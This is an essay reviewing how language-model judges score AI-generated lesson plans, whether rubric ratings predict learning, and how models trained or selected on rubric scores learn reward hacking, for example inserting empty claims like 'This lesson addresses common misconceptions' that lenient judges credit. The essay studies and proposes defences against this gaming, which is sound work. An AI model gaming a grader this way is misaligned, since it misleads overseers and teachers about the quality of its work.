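Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks. The study by He and colleagues used 12 units chosen for their high quality, and Gemini gave them an average of 2.96 out of 3, so it must have awarded the top mark at least 95% of the time. A program that always awarded a 3 might have done as well. The experts also saw each model's score before deciding whether they agreed, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

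Claude was much stricter, with an average of 2.18. In one lesson, pupils design insulation to keep a cup of water warm. Claude gave it a 1 because pupils didn't have to explain why their design worked, GPT-4o gave it a 2, and Gemini gave it a 3 because pupils revised their designs using real temperature data. Although the experts rejected most of Claude's scores, they accepted 81.6% of its reasons. So they often agreed with what Claude noticed, but thought it counted too heavily against the lesson. A judge this strict might be more useful for finding weak lessons, but we can't test that with a set of 12 good units.

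Agreement between judge models is also weak evidence that their scores are right. GPT-4o and Gemini gave identical scores in 88 of 108 cases (81%), but both gave generous scores. If neither ever scored below 2, they would have matched about 78% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of less than 0.2.

Researchers have begun to use newer models as judges, but they don't always check them against teachers. *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large to score lecture clips, partly on instructional design. It kept an average only if the three scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. This rule removes clear disagreements, but it would miss cases where all three models score too high by a similar amount.

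Results from other professions are more encouraging. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and models checked whether answers to professional problems met each item on a rubric. The model o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.603 and 0.589, respectively). Judging each item yes or no is probably easier than deciding whether a phenomenon "drives" a lesson to an adequate or an extensive degree. Developers could split broad lesson criteria into narrower yes-or-no questions, but these might miss some of what the broad criteria covered.

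The newest models that researchers have compared with experts on a full lesson rubric appear to date from 2025. Current models would probably do better because they are more capable and handle long documents more reliably. But the experts' scores for the sculpture lesson differ by two points, so even a more capable model would have no single correct score to match.

### Oak's judge and its teachers

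Oak National Academy compared its judge model with teachers on one narrow question. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which scored 4,985 lessons from Aila. Users had helped to create 2,249 of these lessons. Aila had produced the other 2,736 in one go, without a user's input or an existing Oak lesson to work from. The judge checked the lessons against 24 benchmarks, such as whether the quiz answers were factual, whether the lesson suited the age group and whether it showed gender bias. It scored 19 of the benchmarks from 1 to 5 and marked the other five true or false.

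The scores were consistently low for distractors, the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Under Oak's benchmark, distractors should differ only minimally from the right answer. Clark and colleagues recruited 20 teachers from Oak's staff, with an average of 14 years' experience, to score a sample of questions on the same scale. They excluded one teacher's scores as unreliable, which left 311 questions.

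The teachers also explained their scores, and their most common complaint was that the wrong answers had the opposite tone to the right one. In *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons*, Clark, Henkel and colleagues give the example of a question about a positive impact of transnational food companies. The right answer is that they create jobs, and all three wrong answers describe something bad. A pupil who understands the word "positive" can answer correctly without knowing any geography. Teachers also marked questions down when the right answer had a different grammatical structure from the wrong ones, or when it was the only option to repeat words from the question.

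They gave top marks when all the options belonged to the same category. One such question asks for the name of the outer edge of a circle and offers circumference, radius, diameter and segment. They also liked distractors based on common misconceptions. In the puddle quiz, "The water turned into air" would be a good distractor.

At first, the judge gave a lower score than the teachers on 75% of the questions. Clark and colleagues then added example questions and the teachers' criteria to its prompt. Weighted kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.32, and the share of identical scores rose from 19% to 27%. The mean squared error fell from 3.83 to 2.95, so the typical gap shrank from about 2.0 points to 1.7, which is still large on a five-point scale.

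The improvement might be smaller on new questions, because Clark and colleagues took the new guidance from the same 311 questions they used to measure the improvement. Only one teacher scored each question, so the study can't separate the judge's errors from ordinary disagreement among teachers. The comparison also covers just one of the 24 benchmarks and doesn't show whether the judge can detect errors in an answer key.

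Even after the change, the judge raised many false alarms. Teachers had given a 1 to only 22% of the questions that the judge scored 1. But it caught most of the worst questions, giving a 1 to 78% of those that teachers had scored 1. Clark and colleagues prefer a strict judge to a lenient one because it is more likely to flag a real problem.

Whether that works depends on what people do with the warnings. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a judge model, used in a live education product, whose main failure was raising too many false alarms. The developers responded by running the same judge several times on one rubric, though they did not compare its results with human labels. A teacher who finds that most warnings are groundless may start to ignore them, but the evidence on this is mixed. The paper cites research which found that product warnings can make people more vigilant.

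Oak also added the teachers' findings to Aila's own instructions. *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, by Clark, Dowland and colleagues, reports that this improved the quiz questions. But the generator and its judge now use the same description of a good distractor, so the judge is unlikely to detect errors in that description. The risk grows if a developer trains a generator to raise the judge's score.

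### Do highly rated materials teach more?

Shawn Datchuk, a professor of special education, recently helped a group of Iowa teachers choose reading textbooks from a state-approved list. In the Miami Herald's *New reading textbooks, same problem* (2026), he recalls that one teacher asked whether any of the books would help pupils learn to read. He replied, "I think so, but I don't know." More than 36 US states publish such lists, typically based on expert opinion.

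*Learning by the Book* (Blazar, Heller and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of whether those opinions predict learning. The study compared progress in maths among fourth and fifth graders (roughly ages nine to eleven) whose schools used different textbooks. It covered six US states over three years and adjusted for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds.

In early analyses, researchers checked whether pupils made more progress with textbooks that EdReports had rated highly. Some versions of the analysis showed an advantage of 0.02 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. That is enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The result did not hold up when they changed the statistical model.

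Their main results support the same conclusion. EdReports had identified four textbooks as most closely aligned with the Common Core, the standards these states shared. Depending on the textbook, pupils using them made between 0.020 SD less and 0.019 SD more progress than pupils using enVision, which was not on EdReports' list of aligned textbooks. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

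This doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewers chose badly. Blazar and colleagues found little difference between the textbooks, with an estimated spread in effectiveness of 0.027 SD in California and zero in the other five states combined. If textbooks all have about the same effect, no rating can predict much. Teachers may also have evened out the differences, as only 7% used their textbook exclusively. And the study would probably have missed an advantage of 0.03 SD or less for a single book.

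Other research suggests that the choice of materials can matter more. Agodini and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned one of four maths curricula to each of 111 schools. Second graders using two of the curricula scored 0.12 and 0.17 SD higher than those using a third. Blazar and colleagues note that these differences are large for education, where having an experienced teacher instead of a novice raises scores by about 0.08 SD. But a difference between curricula doesn't show that reviewers could have predicted which would do best.

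The same problem affects a figure in EdReports' *Why materials matter*, which promotes good materials by citing a gain of 3.6 percentile points from using a "top ranked program" in fourth or fifth grade maths. The number matches an estimate by the economist Thomas Kane in Education Next's *Never Judge a Book By Its Cover*. Kane ranked the textbooks by their pupils' test results, not by expert ratings. His estimate therefore shows what schools might gain from textbooks that have already produced good results, but it is no evidence that reviewers can identify those textbooks by reading them. *Learning by the Book*, which Kane also worked on, found much smaller differences.

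The US reading programme Bookworms shows how far ratings and results can diverge. *The Effects of Bookworms Literacy Curriculum on Student Achievement in Grades 2-5* followed 8,806 pupils in 17 elementary schools. Peak (2025) reports in *When schools buy new reading programs, they look to EdReports* that pupils scored 16% higher by the end of fifth grade after their schools adopted the programme, or about five months of extra learning. The study did not assign schools at random, so other changes in those schools could account for some of the gain.

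EdReports reviewed Bookworms three times and never gave it the top rating. In the first review, EdReports found too little formal writing instruction, so one of the programme's authors added new lessons. In the second, it used the same rubric but criticised the programme for having too few sets of texts on a single topic. After another revision, EdReports gave Bookworms its lowest score yet, partly because the phonics lessons were optional for skilled readers, a point it had not raised in either earlier review. The programme changed between reviews, so its scores should have differed, but the changing objections also raise doubts about the scores' reliability.

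### Rubrics as a way to screen out bad lessons

A rubric might still catch bad materials even if it can't rank good ones. The reading researcher Timothy Shanahan told Peak that alignment with standards is reasonable to check when nobody has tested a programme directly. Almost no newly generated lessons have been tested directly. In *10 Years of EdReports*, EdReports calls its reviews a starting point and warns that a green rating, its highest, "should not necessarily mean go".

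EdReports' ratings of reading programmes give this argument some support. It gave its lowest scores to the two programmes most closely associated with teaching children to guess words from pictures or context, a method that research has discredited. But it gave top ratings to others that included similar advice. One of them, ARC Core, told teachers that "feet" was an acceptable answer when a child misread "paws".

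Peak explains that the rubric mainly rewarded programmes for covering the standards and rarely penalised them for including things they should have left out, so publishers could raise their scores by adding material. In November 2024, EdReports released a new rubric that automatically fails any programme with evidence of the guessing method and penalises those with more content than a teacher can cover in a year.

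A rubric for generated lessons could have similar rules, such as failing any lesson with a wrong answer key, whatever its total score. This would stop strong scores elsewhere from making up for the error, as they can for inadequate science in the EQuIP totals. A reviewer or judge model would still have to notice the error.

Expert ratings might also predict learning better for generated lessons than for textbooks. The textbooks in the six-state study came from established publishers or public projects, and most followed the same standards. Generated lessons probably vary more, and some contain errors that a publisher's editor would catch. Ratings could be useful for telling a sound lesson from one with a wrong explanation, even if they can't be used to tell two good textbooks apart. To test this, researchers would have to score a mix of generated lessons, including weak ones, and compare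 how much pupils learned from each.

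## How can a model score well on a rubric without writing a better lesson?

Rubric gaming raises a lesson's rubric score without improving the lesson. Researchers usually call it reward hacking, but it doesn't require an intention to cheat. If a judge model credits a lesson for something it doesn't contain, any process that favours high scores will favour lessons with that omission.

Experiments in medicine and science clearly show that a model can score well on a rubric without writing better, and several remedies reduce the problem. No published study appears to have tested for it in generated lessons, so any estimate of how badly it would affect them must be inferred from other kinds of writing.

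### From rubric to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a formula that much later work uses. A judge model marks each criterion *j* as met (*c*ⱼ = 1) or not met (*c*ⱼ = 0), and each criterion has a weight *w*ⱼ. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

reward = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ.

Suppose a rubric for a lesson on adding fractions has five equally weighted criteria: the objective is clear, the maths is correct, the practice tasks match the explanation, the explanation deals with misconceptions, and there is support for pupils who struggle. A first draft meets only the first three, so its reward is 0.6.

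To earn the fourth mark honestly, the lesson has to address a mistake such as ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, which pupils make by adding the tops and the bottoms. It could ask them to draw the fractions as bars and notice that ⅖ is smaller than the ½ they started with. That takes a diagram, a question and some explanation. The generator could instead leave the teaching unchanged and add two sentences, "This lesson addresses common misconceptions" and "Teachers should offer differentiated support." A lenient judge now gives the lesson 1.0. A strict judge looks for the misconception and the support, finds neither, and still gives it 0.6.

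Many of the experiments below use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with a group of answers to the same request. If *R* is one answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, then

advantage = (*R* − μ) / σ.

Training favours answers with a positive advantage. Suppose the generator writes eight fractions lessons and two of them include the empty announcements. The lenient judge gives those two 1.0 and the other six 0.6, so the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. The two lessons get an advantage of about +1.7 and the rest get about −0.6. The model will include the announcements more often, because they are the only difference the judge rewarded. With the strict judge, all eight lessons score 0.6, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

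Developers use rubric rewards because they often work. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, Gunjal and colleagues' best model scored up to 31% higher than a model they had trained on a judge's plain 1–10 ratings. For the best model, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, instead of adding up separate marks.

### Gaming without reinforcement learning

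Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts can have the same effect without any training. Suppose one draft in ten contains the empty announcements, and only those drafts score 1.0. The chance that a batch of 16 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, so about 81% of the lessons that teachers see would have the fault.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports this kind of inflation in programming, where automatic tests show whether each program works. Judges choosing among 16 programs often accepted more than the tests supported. Changing one word of the instructions made some judges go from too strict to far too lenient. Having the judge solve the problem before scoring helped only when the judge was able to solve it. A lesson judge could similarly work out the quiz answers before looking at the answer key.

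Selection can also improve the output. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges picked the best of several answers and a separate, larger model graded the choice. The chosen answers scored 7.8 points higher than a single unselected answer when the judges chose from 4, and 17.2 points higher when they chose from 40. Because the grader was also a model, it may have shared some of the judges' mistakes.

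How much selection helps depends on whether the judge can compare drafts of the same lesson. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with true quality. When it had to choose the best answer to a particular prompt, it captured only 21% of the gain from a perfect choice. Similarly, a lesson judge's scores could match teachers' views that fractions lessons tend to be weaker than counting lessons, but fail to identify the best of eight drafts of the same fractions lesson.

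Some teachers already have tools that allow this kind of selection. Learning Commons (2026) describes Eduaide, a lesson tool with about 100 school district partners, which shows teachers an automatic evaluation of the content they generate. Learning Commons and Eduaide are tracking whether teachers then edit the content or run the generator again. A teacher who reruns it until the score looks good is selecting by score, though she may also read each version.

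Fine-tuning a model on the highest-scoring outputs trains it to produce more like them. *RubricHub* (2026) uses a typical method, in which several models answer each question, a judge scores the answers, and the best one above a threshold becomes a training example. Clark and colleagues recommend a similar method for lessons, but they would fine-tune on plans whose good scores are "aligned between evaluators", so a human reader has to agree with the judge. That reader could reject the fractions lesson with the empty announcements. A developer who needs thousands of examples may be tempted to skip the human review.

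The evidence on this kind of fine-tuning is fairly reassuring. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), fine-tuning a small model on answers released with RubricHub raised its score from 54.1 to 66.3 on doctor-written criteria not used in training. Reinforcement learning on rubric scores lowered the same model's score to 26.0. RubricHub's answers came from several models, so the fine-tuned model may have been imitating stronger ones.

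High-scoring examples can still be poor training data. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) compares fine-tuning on good answers with fine-tuning on deliberately flawed answers that still scored highly. Just ten good answers raised the model's average score from 8.06 to about 8.85, while the flawed answers helped much less.

Clark and colleagues also plan an "improvement agent" that would revise Aila's lessons using the judge's feedback before teachers see them. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examines gaming in a similar loop. One model edits an essay and another scores it and suggests changes, both using the same rubric. No weights change, but the edits can still raise the judge's score without improving the essay. The researchers collected separate human ratings to check for this.

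### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a rising rubric score comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs, which is cheap and fairly weak, and GPT-OSS-120B in others, which is stronger and costs more to run.

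Every 25 training steps, the researchers gave the answers to a panel of three more capable models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not 25 steps earlier. The "exploitation rate" is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three models rejected. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three models reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%.

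| Subject | Training judge | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. By the end, the panel rejected most of the new credits the weak judge gave. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but the panel still rejected roughly a fifth of its new credits.

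Using a larger model to write the answers didn't solve the problem. Versions with 14 and 32 billion weights gave better answers overall, but with the weak judge their exploitation rates rose about as much as the smaller model's. The problem also appeared on HealthBench, where the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

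The panel could be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' judgments with those of medical and science experts and found about as much agreement as other studies have found between two experts. Requiring all three members to reject a credit also makes the estimate more conservative. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

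### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 of these mistaken credits and used language models to sort them by cause. The causes fell into three groups of similar size. The invented examples below show how each kind of mistake could arise with a fractions lesson.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for two things and the judge settles for one. A rubric says, "Names a common misconception and includes a task that corrects it." The lesson warns that pupils may add the denominators but has no task about it, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
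- **Treating something implied as if it were stated (34.6%).** A rubric says, "Explains how the teacher will check understanding before moving on." The plan says, "Once pupils are confident with equivalent fractions, begin addition." The judge assumes there must be a check, but the teacher has no question to ask.
- **Matching the topic instead of the requirement (29.4%).** A rubric says, "Pupils compare fractions with different denominators." The worksheet asks whether ²⁄₇ or ⁵⁄₇ is larger. It is about comparing fractions, so the judge accepts it, but pupils only have to compare 2 and 5.

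The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same and barely changed during training. A developer can therefore test a judge on a few dozen lessons with these faults before using it for training.

### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

Even with a perfect judge, a rubric that omits something important would still be a problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong judge with answers from the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

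The trained model's longer answers help explain the reversal. They had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, which let them cover more of the rubric, but they also made more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. In ratings made without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, the model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

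About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a named symptom or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to being correct or avoiding faults. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead the reader or waste their time. EdReports' old rubric gave textbook publishers a similar incentive.

The judges without the rubric were models, not doctors, and their instructions still asked them to rate conciseness and count false claims. This probably favoured the original model's shorter answers. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where the rubric gives more weight to avoiding faults. The trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the first set of rubrics.

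A rubric can make judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges medical answers that practitioners had approved, each paired with an altered version. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric. But nobody had trained a model to do well on those rubrics. A rubric that helps judges assess ordinary answers may be a poor guide to answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy it.

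*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the reversal to adding up the marks. In a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the most important point by collecting several easy ones. One trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that question. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

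The researchers tested this by editing 300 answers from the untrained model. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. An answer with both edits would therefore score higher than before. Halving the maximum length during training barely improved the doctors' measure (27.1, compared with 26.0), so length alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

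Both explanations could apply to the same lesson rubric. When criteria are missing, a model can add bad material without losing points, and a weighted sum can even raise its score for doing so.

### Would the same thing happen with lessons?

The studies above tested answers to questions, while a lesson is longer and has to work with a class. A developer would also usually score every lesson with the same rubric. Using the same rubric could make gaming worse, because a sentence that wrongly earns credit once could earn it in every lesson.

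But results vary a lot by type of task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on summed rubric scores lowered the measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. In writing tasks, the measure rose by 16.0 points, and two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The researchers don't know why. A lesson plan partly resembles both the writing and the science tasks, so it is hard to predict which result it would follow.

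Oak's rubric also looks less vulnerable than the medical ones. Clark and colleagues list all 24 of its benchmarks, and about eight concern correctness or avoiding faults, such as factual answers, internal consistency, repeated questions and gender bias. However, none directly penalises padding.

Oak's judge was stricter than its teachers on average, which should also make gaming harder. But even a strict judge is sometimes too generous, and those are the cases that allow gaming. After Oak revised the instructions, the judge scored 33 of the 311 quiz questions higher than the teachers did. If a developer selected questions for their high scores, those 33 would be over-represented.

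### Stronger judges and better rubrics

The simplest remedy is to use a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, this cut the loss in overall quality, rated without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A stronger judge can be expensive, because it has to score every draft. At the prices listed in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini.

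Developers can also change how the marks add up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a fractions lesson is marked on ten criteria, each of which counts for 0.1, and fails only the one for correct maths because of an error in its worked example. A simple sum gives it 0.9. If correct maths is grouped with two other criteria, the lesson loses credit for all three and scores 0.7.

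Each group also has a "failure clause", which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. With both changes, the trained model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria instead of 26.0, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The failure clauses accounted for about two points of the trained model's gain. The trained model also covered slightly more of the original rubric. Asking the judge for one overall score did almost as well as grouping, at 36.7 on the doctors' criteria.

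Nobody can list every fault in advance, so some developers add penalties as they discover new ways models game the rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system called DR Tulu, which writes new negative rules when it detects gaming during training. Another system, StitchCUDA, combines the rubric with a test of whether the generated program runs. Software could similarly check a maths lesson by calculating the answers and comparing them with the answer key. This would cover only part of the lesson, because software can't run a class discussion.

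*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than Rubric Dropout, looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that earns full marks but contains a serious fault, a separate judge confirms the fault, and another model rewrites the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For the fractions lesson, the first model might submit the version with empty announcements. The rewritten rubric could then require the lesson to show a specific wrong answer, explain why it is wrong and give pupils a task that exposes it.

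The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, 3.1 percentage points more than the best competing method. Rubrics that a model wrote without any attacks did so 70.1% of the time. When the attacker only described a possible fault instead of writing out a faulty answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. Models trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. The researchers call this "indirect evidence" of less gaming, since they didn't measure gaming itself.

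### Rubric Dropout and knowing when to stop

Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric unchanged but, at each training step, removes a random selection of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all the drafts for one request, so their scores remain comparable. An empty sentence about misconceptions earns nothing when the misconceptions criterion is removed, while a lesson that is better in many ways will probably score well whichever criteria are left. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

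In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged models of three sizes during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the results. When no rubric criteria were dropped during training, the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% on Claude's score and then got worse, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Dropping 60% in medicine was slightly worse than dropping none.

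Quality still declined after its peak, only more slowly. In science, the largest model fell by 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without it.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when the criteria overlap. If a rubric states the same requirement *r* times and each copy is dropped independently with probability *f*, all the copies are dropped with probability *f*ʳ. Three of Oak's benchmarks concern misconceptions. If a sentence could satisfy all three and each had a 50% chance of being dropped, the sentence would go unrewarded only 12.5% of the time. Dropping related criteria together raises that to 50%, and in the experiments this "block dropout" gave better results at every model size.

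Since quality often peaks early, a developer can also stop training at the right moment. The training judge is no help with this, because its score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers *y* to a question *x*, and measured how likely the model would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

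gap = average of [log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*y* | *x*, rubric)], per token.

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training. In every run, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

The same experiment suggests that a developer might not need to train on the rubric. With the rubric in its prompt, the original model met about 75% of the medical criteria by weight, according to the panel. After training with the weak judge, it never reached 40% without the rubric in its prompt. The comparison favors prompting because those rubrics often contained the facts that the answer needed. A lesson rubric wouldn't show the model how to explain fractions well, but it is the same for every lesson and easy to include in a prompt.

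### Readers who haven't seen the rubric

People who don't know the rubric can notice faults it doesn't cover. A developer could show teachers two versions of a lesson, one written before training and one after, without saying which is which, and ask which they would rather teach. If the rubric score has gone up but teachers prefer the older lessons, the model has probably learned to raise its score without writing better lessons. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal a large decline but could miss a small one.

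None of the studies above measured how well this works with human readers, but expert comparisons seem to pick up something students also notice. In *StudentBench* (2026), experts compared lesson plans and practice problems from several AI tutors for a graduate admissions test. Tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred tended to have fewer students dispute their answers (a rank correlation of 0.77). The students weren't always right, and the experts answered set questions instead of giving a free overall judgement.

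Another check needs no readers and can be done before any training. The developer adds a sentence such as "This lesson addresses common misconceptions" to some ordinary lessons and scores them again. If the scores rise, the judge is giving credit for the claim itself, and training would teach the generator to include such claims.

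## What goes wrong in lessons that look finished?

A generated lesson usually has every heading filled in, so its faults are mostly in what the parts contain and how they fit together. Reviewers of AI-written teaching materials in 2025 and 2026 reported anything from almost no errors to problems in two thirds of the items, largely because they counted different things. Experts who didn't know which quiz questions were AI-written accepted just as many from two general models as from a publisher.

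### From visible faults to hidden ones

A teacher can find some faults by reading the lesson or looking something up. Others are hidden errors, which appear only when someone works through the questions, compares the lesson with the rest of the unit or tries to teach it.

False facts and invented sources are the easiest problems to check, because a search is usually enough, but they can still be very common. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons*, Lin, Rao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o real research papers and had it write 15 lessons for training tutors. The raters accepted the references as genuine in only one lesson.

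Finding a wrong answer key takes more effort, because someone has to work out each answer. Suppose a generator writes a lesson for nine-year-olds on the perimeter of rectangles. The worksheet asks for the perimeter of a rectangle 6 cm long and 4 cm wide, and the key multiplies the sides to get 24 cm instead of adding them to get 20 cm. A teacher who works out the answers will catch this. She may miss the same mistake in a worked solution for a square with 4 cm sides, which tells pupils to multiply the length by the width and gets 16 cm. That happens to be the correct perimeter, but a pupil who uses the same method on the 6 cm by 4 cm rectangle will get 24.

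A multiple-choice question can also have two right answers. "Which rectangle has a perimeter of 20 cm?" might offer 6 by 4, 7 by 3, 5 by 2 and 8 by 4. The key lists 6 by 4, which is correct, so a reviewer who checks only the key won't notice that 7 by 3 is correct too. Other questions have no right answer among their options. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes one from a data science course whose answer, according to the lectures, was the list [[1, 2], [4, 5], [7, 8]]. The model had the course materials in its prompt, but none of the options it wrote matched that list.

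A lesson's questions can all be correct and still not test its objective. If pupils are supposed to explain why two rectangles with the same area can have different perimeters, a quiz of calculations won't show whether they can. The wording of a task can hide this mismatch. In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) found many generated activities that told pupils to "analyze" something but only required them to explain or apply what the teacher had told them.

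A lesson can cite a standard without teaching it. *EDUMATH* (Christ, Molitz and colleagues, 2025) discusses a standard that covers single-step multiplication of whole numbers up to 100. A problem about buying four packs of six pencils and giving five away involves multiplication, but it takes two steps. A teacher would have to compare the problem with the full text of the standard to notice the mismatch.

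Mistakes in the order of a unit's lessons are even harder to spot, because each lesson can be fine by itself. Lesson 2 might ask for the missing side of a rectangle with an area of 24 square centimetres, although pupils don't learn division until lesson 5. A model that writes one lesson at a time doesn't have access to the others unless someone includes them in its prompt.

Finally, some activities won't work in a particular classroom. Suppose a plan allows 20 minutes for eight groups to measure the playground with a trundle wheel, and each group needs ten minutes. The activity fits if the class has eight wheels but takes 40 minutes if it has two, and nobody can tell from the plan alone how many the class has.

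### Measured error rates

Christ and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, write 3,012 maths word problems with worked solutions for US grades 3 to 5 (roughly ages eight to eleven). US teachers judged whether each problem had exactly one correct answer, an accurate solution and suitable content, and whether it fitted the intended standard. Only 1,552 problems (52%) met all four criteria.

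The 48% that failed may include problems with correct answers, because a solution also failed if its reasoning was confusing or too complicated. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, could also reject problems that the teachers had accepted, but it couldn't accept those they had rejected. The first two teachers agreed 90% of the time on whether a problem was solvable, but only 66% of the time on whether it met all four criteria. An earlier study, *MATHWELL* (2024), shows how much the pass rate depends on what counts as passing. Teachers found accurate solutions in 87% of its 5,084 generated problems, but only 58% met every criterion.

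Fine-tuning on checked problems appears to help small models with this task. Christ and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on the accepted problems and about 1,000 human-written ones, and it matched larger open models. A judge model scored the output, though the researchers had aligned the judge with teachers' feedback.

The error rate was much lower for AI feedback on statistics exams. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports at least one error in 167 of 2,389 feedback texts, or 7%. The errors ranged from a single wrong word to a wrong explanation of a statistical concept. Of the 167 faulty texts, 137 were responses to incorrect answers, where the student most needed a sound explanation.

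Results can be better still when the task is narrow. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), university experts read AI-written descriptions of the misconceptions behind students' wrong answers in immunology and physiology. They gave 94% the top rating and saw no invented facts. By contrast, *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* reports that about two thirds of the generated questions were rejected, but for giveaway clues as well as errors. In one question, for example, every wrong option contained a "not" and the right one didn't.

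Even a low error rate matters when a lesson has many parts. If each of ten questions independently had a 7% chance of an error, the share of quizzes with at least one would be

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

In practice errors tend to cluster, so fewer quizzes would be affected, but some of those would contain several.

### Human-made materials have errors too

A fair comparison needs the same topics, the same reviewers and no labels showing who wrote what. *From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison of reading questions for Portuguese elementary school pupils. Eighteen teachers and publishing staff reviewed 180 multiple-choice questions in late 2024, with three people judging each one. A quarter of the questions came from the online platform of Porto Editora, Portugal's largest publisher, and the rest came from three AI systems.

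| Writer | Faulty question | Unclear options | Problem with the answer | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's authors | 3 | 2 | 7 | 33 of 45 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 4 | 5 | 33 of 45 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 33 of 45 |
| Small fine-tuned model, then Gemma-2-27B | 6 | 2 | 12 | 25 of 45 |

The publisher and the two general models tied at 73%, although with 45 questions each, the margin of error is about 13 points. Their faults were also similar. The most common problem with the publisher's and GPT-4o's answers was that none of the options matched the answer in the story. The general models also wrote some questions that had no basis in the story, such as one about why a mother got angry with her eldest daughter, when she never did.

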